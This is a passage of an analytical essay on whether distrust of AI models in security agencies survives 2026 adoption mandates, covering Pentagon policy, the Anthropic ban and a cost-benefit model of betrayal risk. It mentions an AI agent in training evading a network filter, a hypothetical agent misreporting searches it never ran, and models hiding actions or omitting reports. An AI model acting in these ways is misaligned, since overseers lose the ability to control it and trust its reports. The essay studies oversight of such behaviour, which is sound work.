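The developers responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press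 Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model planned for October.

It is not clear whether any security agency limited its own use of AI agents in response. In August, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer cited incidents of this kind when he called for firmer boundaries on secret networks. The Pentagon's most visible step was to expand its use of AI. Five days after METR's report, and on the day Anthropic published its account of what it had paused, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join GenAI.mil.

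This seems to count against the fourth premise, though it shouldn't be given too much weight. The Pentagon's arrangement with OpenAI dated from February. A chatbot that drafts letters on a closed government platform has far less opportunity to do harm than an agent with hacking tools, so an official could reasonably have decided that the July attack had little to do with it. The developers were also selective in their caution, mostly pausing training and testing, where the failures had occurred. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September.

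The developers were also the wrong comparison, because they had more reason to act than any customer. They owned the agents that had misbehaved, had the logs, and faced the victims' complaints. The premise is about civilian users, so the useful question is whether banks, hospitals and manufacturers took permissions away from their agents that summer. Some may have done so within days, but neither McKinsey's figures nor the Census figures on adoption would show it, because both measure whether companies use AI, not whether they have recently restricted its access.

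### What public silence proves

If an outsider hears of no new restriction at an intelligence agency, that is some evidence that there was none, but its strength depends on how likely the news was to get out. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular agency tightened its rules on AI agents after July. If news of such a change would become public one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers that probability only to about 47 per cent. If it would become public eight times in ten, hearing nothing lowers the probability to about 17 per cent.

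The Space Force's 2023 ban on web-based chatbots affected at least 500 people, and Reuters reported it within weeks. A ban covering the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil would surely have surfaced too, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that the Pentagon did not impose one. A narrower measure would be nearly invisible. If an official had withdrawn one AI agent's permission to write to a shared folder in one compartment, the change would have appeared only in a secret system's paperwork. The agency would have had good reason to keep it secret, since announcing a new safeguard would reveal to an enemy where the old ones were weak.

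Secrecy hides decisions to give AI models access as well as decisions to restrict them. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, would not tell reporters whether the agency was using generative AI for anything important on its classified networks. There is no more evidence that the hidden decisions are mostly restrictions than that they are mostly grants of access. Officials' public statements are skewed toward adoption, because a rising number of users makes a better announcement than a refused application.

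Companies are often silent too. A bank that withdrew its AI agents in August would have been reluctant to tell its customers why. An auditor with the right clearances could assess the agencies' side of the comparison by counting the authorities to operate that they refused, narrowed or suspended between July and October 2026, and reading the reasons given. Assessing the companies' side would require a survey that asked them the same thing.

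## Orders to adopt AI quickly and pressure from rivals

The fifth premise is that if some officers in a security agency distrust its AI models, their distrust will survive orders to adopt AI and the fear of falling behind a rival. That depends on whether anyone who doubts a model has the power to refuse it, and whether superiors let the refusal stand. Most of the public evidence comes from the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies in 2026, when political leaders issued several orders to move faster and one to stop using a particular company's models.

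### Who can refuse a model

The official who signs a system's authority to operate has the most direct power over it. He can refuse approval, grant it, or grant it on conditions, such as letting an agent read files but not send anything off its network. He doesn't need to prove that the model is disloyal. But he is allowed to accept a doubtful model if the agency needs it badly enough, so his superiors can change his decision, without breaking any rule, by convincing him that the need is greater than he thought.

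On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, which re-established a Committee on National Security Systems. The committee can order an agency to take "any lawful action" on a system to protect it from a known or "reasonably suspected" threat. The director of the National Security Agency can issue similar emergency directives when the threat is substantial. On paper, either could have a suspect model taken off secret networks without proof that it had done anything wrong, which is close to the rule that adjudicators apply to people.

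But the power covers only threats to information security, such as an agent that might copy files to an outsider. It probably would not cover a model that leaves inconvenient reports out of a summary, although Graves worries about that more than about theft.

A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members are the NSA's representative and the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government as a whole. Under Trump's memorandum, the committee must also take over whichever of the NSA's standing binding directives are worth keeping, and the NSA must then rescind its own versions. The NSA keeps sole control only of emergency orders. For routine restrictions, it now has to work with officials whose offices run or oversee the affected systems, and one of them, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is also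 under orders to get AI approved faster.

### The Pentagon's January memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave those orders in the Department of War memo of 9 January 2026. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race that the United States would be running for the foreseeable future. In his best-known sentence, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

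Hegseth never defined "alignment", and the sentence has at least three possible meanings. CNAS reads it as being about whether models do what people intend. It might instead refer to political values, since Hegseth complains later in the memo about models with ideological "tuning". Or it may be ordinary office language for getting everyone to agree before acting. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in that everyday sense, to describe policies that match one another, and the sentence ends a passage on speed that doesn't mention how models behave. Treating it as a considered decision to tolerate treacherous AI would be rash. But an officer who asks for more time because a model worries him will get the same answer whichever meaning Hegseth intended.

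The rest of the memo does more to weaken his position. Hegseth lists authorities to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with testing and certification. Suppose that an assessor refuses to let a new agent read our missile analyst's files, because in his trials it twice reported searches that it had never run. The manager of the project has several ways round him:

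- She can go to the Barrier Removal Board, which the under secretary for research and engineering convenes every month, and ask it to waive the rule behind the refusal. The board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute.
- She can look for another part of the Pentagon that has already approved the agent. Hegseth wants "rapid ATO reciprocity", under which one office accepts an authority to operate that another has granted.
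- If hers is one of the department's priority projects, she can let the delay appear in the monthly figures on speed of deployment, which go to the deputy secretary.

She can use any of these without showing that the assessor was wrong about the agent.

Reciprocity is meant to spare a second office from repeating months of work, but it lets the least suspicious assessor in the department decide for the others. Approval for an agent that orders spare parts is weak evidence of how the same agent would behave with access to secret reports. In Anthropic's experiments, the same models behaved well or badly depending on the pressures in the scenario.

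The board can't waive statutes, which gives the assessor some protection. By law, agencies must secure their computer systems in proportion to the risk, and the Pentagon must develop standard ways of assessing AI models. But the detailed steps for granting an authority to operate come mostly from the executive branch's own policies, so the board can probably waive many of them. The memo doesn't require it to publish its waivers. A list of them, with reasons, would be some of the best evidence on whether doubts about models survive the mandate.

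Funding adds to the pressure. Hegseth wants decisions about future funding to depend mainly on measures of how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect the mission. Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face budget reviews. An office that keeps an agent away from its files will therefore show low usage and may lose funding the following year. Offices don't have to report how many agents they refused or caught misbehaving.

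Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The government allows itself far more time to process a Top Secret clearance. A model is quicker to test than a person, and a developer could let the Pentagon start testing before the release. But the deadline is the same for a minor update as for a model with new capabilities.

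### Blame for delay

The assessor who blocks an agent risks his own reputation. If he thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that it will betray its users, he also thinks there is a 97 per cent chance that he is blocking a sound agent. His superiors will see what was lost through the delay, and in most cases will never see anything that justified it. If he approves the agent and it does betray its users, he will probably have another job by the time the damage comes to light. That may take years, as it did with Ames, or happen only because somebody else reveals it, as with Vault 7.

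This imbalance existed before the January memo, but the memo brings blame for delay faster and more publicly. Its seven-day rule on refusing data requests is the clearest example.

A mandate can overcome suspicion and still leave older obstacles in place. The six-month wait for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was far longer than 30 days, although adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model already in place. Slow engineering and paperwork may still be holding back more AI than officers' doubts are, and they are the obstacles the Barrier Removal Board is best placed to remove.

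### Speed and control in the president's order

The president extended the mandate to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11. The published order, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay".

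Its language on control is also stronger than the January memo's. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and Trump defines each word. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. That is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and it goes beyond checking whether the outputs look right. Controllability means that people can watch what a system does, see the results and step in to correct it.

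An officer who distrusted a model could quote these definitions in a refusal. If he could show that the agent in his trials had hidden what it was doing, he could argue that nobody could monitor it, so it failed the president's test. But the order doesn't set a minimum level of steerability or controllability, so the manager could reply that her model was controllable enough. An agency that uses a model through its vendor may also be unable to shape the model's internal behaviour, whatever the definition requires.

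The order gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to send the White House standard methods for testing AI, which might settle such a quarrel. They had the same deadline for rewriting their purchasing rules so that they could bring in new models faster. The order doesn't make new models wait for the new tests. The White House will publish the methods only where it thinks that appropriate, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the deadline was met. The same is true of the classified annex, due on 3 September.

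The assurance clause shows that the drafters feared outside interference most. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A misaligned model is neither a company nor an adversary in the usual sense. The general language about control applies to it, but the one detailed safeguard is against outsiders who interfere with a model that would otherwise do its job.

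This safeguard could even make it harder to restrict a faulty model. If the armed forces had depended on one of the models covered by OpenAI's September pause, a contract written to satisfy Trump's clause could have stopped the company from switching off the model's tools without the government's approval. That requirement makes sense because a commander cannot have a supplier disabling his systems in the middle of a battle. But it would leave the decision to officials who might know less about the fault than the developer.

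In the order, the president told agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his policy. An agency head can waive this requirement for a company for no more than a year, and must personally report the waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The January memo sets no comparable time limit or reporting rule when the Barrier Removal Board waives a testing requirement.

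### The ban on Anthropic

Trump and Hegseth had already tried to remove a supplier whose models the armed forces valued. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, a term that Hegseth's January memo had ordered into every AI contract. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that national security made its removal urgent.

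The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban was announced, so the ban immediately faced a wartime test. Hegseth had allowed six months for the removal, and his chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out the details in a memo of 6 March. CBS News reported that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that only Davies could grant an exception. According to a Reuters report carried by Firstpost, exemptions would be for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", where the work was critical and no viable alternative existed, and the unit would need a plan for reducing the risk. These conditions are sensible, but they allow a sufficiently important mission to keep using a product that the Pentagon has called a danger to national security.

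The deadline then moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Hegseth's announcement set it at 27 August, Davies's first memo moved it to 2 September, and her second, signed on 2 April, moved it to 29 September. The second memo was nearly identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Contractors had to find every product that relied on Anthropic, which was hard because software companies often build on one another's services without the customer knowing.

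As of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using the company's products. But people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude worked inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which is run by the company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher who worked on the aircraft experiments with Horowitz, told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

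The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly did more than finish old work. Axios, which disclosed the agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos in April, also reported that use was spreading within the department. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to the Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, though the BBC's sources also said Pentagon staff used Mythos throughout the dispute.

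Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency had lost access to a newer version. The White House order evidently stopped at least some of the people whom the Pentagon's label had not. The limits may have had nothing to do with doubts about the model.

The security label did end the Pentagon's use of a tool that its officers wanted, but this took about seven months, during a war, even with the backing of the president and the defence secretary. Officers with far less backing would presumably find it harder to remove such a tool. An agency that discovered a misaligned model in a system like Maven would have to do much the same work to find and replace it. An emergency directive could require the agency to act at once, if anyone was willing to issue one while commanders were relying on the system.

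### What the Pentagon feared about Claude

The ban would be good evidence for the fifth premise if distrust of the model had caused it. Two courts examined the government's reasons and reached different results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws Hegseth had used. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. An internal Pentagon memo had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. She also found that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

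On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might train in restrictions that would stop it from performing military tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Unlike Judge Lin, the majority thought the ban resulted from the contract dispute, not the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about hostile or deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading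 could apply to any contractor who enforced terms the government disliked.

Like the official definition of an insider, the majority's reading doesn't depend on motive. A court that doesn't require bad intentions from a company might not require them from a model either, and a future secretary might use the same law to exclude a model that had behaved deceptively. In this case, though, the government's evidence was about refusals and terms of use rather than deception. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply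 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and the company had since resolved the refusals.

A commander has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order, and many people would say an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But a model that openly refuses because its maker trained it to poses a different danger from one that appears to cooperate while doing something else. The officials acted against a supplier that limited what its model would do, and the NSA's reported enthusiasm for Mythos suggests that at least some of them trusted the model itself.

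The case may also lead other AI companies to conclude that it is safer to set fewer limits on their models, since the developer was excluded from defence work for keeping its own. That would weaken one of the few restraints that an adoption mandate doesn't control. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the two rulings leave the ban in place for defence work while the California decision stands.

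Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

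### The cost of falling behind

Fear of a rival changes what counts as a reasonable risk. Suppose an agency fields a model if the gain from using it, plus the harm from falling behind a rival without it, is greater than the chance of betrayal multiplied by the damage a betrayal would do. The figures here are invented and can be in any units, as long as the units are the same throughout.

Suppose a betrayal by the model would do 1,000 units of damage and deploying it would bring a gain of 10. Without a rival, the agency should accept a chance of betrayal of up to 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. If lagging behind a rival would do 40 units of harm, deploying the model is worth 50, and the agency should accept a chance of up to 5 per cent.

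An officer who puts the chance at 3 per cent expects damage of 30. He wins the argument when that is weighed against the gain of 10 alone, but loses it when the total is 50. His opinion of the model hasn't changed, and nobody has found a mistake in it, but his distrust no longer leads to restraint.

This is the most serious problem for the fifth premise because it doesn't depend on leaders being foolish or reckless. If falling behind would do that much harm, overruling the officer is the right decision. The calculation also shows where his objection might still prevail.

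He can propose limits instead of a refusal. Suppose that confining the agent to a few compartments halves the gain to 5, avoids 30 of the 40 units of lag, and cuts the possible damage to 100:

| Choice | Gain | Lag avoided | Expected damage at 3 per cent | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not field the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Field it with limited access | 5 | 30 | 3 | 32 |
| Field it with full access | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

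Limited access is now the best choice, and it remains better than full access whenever the chance of betrayal is above about 1.7 per cent. At a 3 per cent chance, an officer loses if he can only say yes or no, but he gets most of what he wanted if he can narrow the agent's access, as need-to-know rules allow. Hegseth's January memo makes this harder by putting pressure on these limits as well as on outright refusals.

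He can also question the damage estimate. Damage grows with the agent's access, so an estimate that was right for a pilot will be too low once the agent reads twenty compartments. If the damage rises to 5,000, the most the agency should accept falls back to 1 per cent, even with the harm from lagging included.

The harm from falling behind a rival is the hardest figure for an official to dispute when deciding whether to trust an AI model. He can test the model, but the estimate of the rival usually comes from others, often people who want the model fielded. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and some intelligence estimates wrongly put the Soviet Union ahead in long-range missiles.

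In the example, the loss of 40 applies only if the rival fields a comparable model. If there is an even chance of that, the expected loss is 20 and the total benefit is 30, which equals the officer's expected damage. The officer therefore wins the argument if the rival is more likely than not to hold back. Intelligence agencies are better placed than anyone to find out whether it will. Trump's June order directs the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI, though it already asserts that America's competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight.

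The rival may be making the same calculation. If two states face these figures and both estimate the chance of betrayal at 3 per cent, each loses 20 by fielding its model, because the expected damage of 30 exceeds the gain of 10. A state that holds back while the other goes ahead loses 40, and if both hold back, neither loses anything. Each would therefore prefer to wait if it were confident the other would too, but will go ahead if it expects the other to. Officers in both countries could be right about their own models and still be overruled. Their agencies' habit of assuming the worst about foreign states would make that outcome more likely, because they would think the rival more likely to go ahead.

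### Whether better security speeds adoption

Defenders of the agencies can answer much of this with the reasonable argument that strong security speeds adoption. People are reluctant to use tools they don't trust, and officials are reluctant to approve them. The CIA gives similar reasons for its AI governance board, and Mahmood argues that better safeguards would remove the main obstacle to AI agents in government. On this view, an assessor who finds a fault in an agent early helps the project's manager.

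The Pentagon's experience with chatbots supports this, since huge numbers of staff began using them once a government network had dealt with the fear of leaks. A good safeguard lowers the chance of harm or the damage it would do. In the calculation above, a safeguard that cut the chance of betrayal from 3 per cent to 0.8 per cent would make the model worth fielding even without a rival, so the officer and the manager would no longer disagree.

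The reply is strongest where someone already knows how to build the safeguard. An engineer can check that a closed network stops leaks, but no comparable product exists for misalignment, and current tests cannot reliably rule it out. Restricting an agent's access and monitoring its actions can reduce the damage, but both make the agent less useful to the agency that bought it.

Sometimes the only safeguard is to wait until researchers understand a model better. An office that has justified its work by promising faster adoption is in a weak position to recommend waiting. Its past successes all ended in approval, and its superiors will reasonably ask which fix would let them go ahead by the end of the month.
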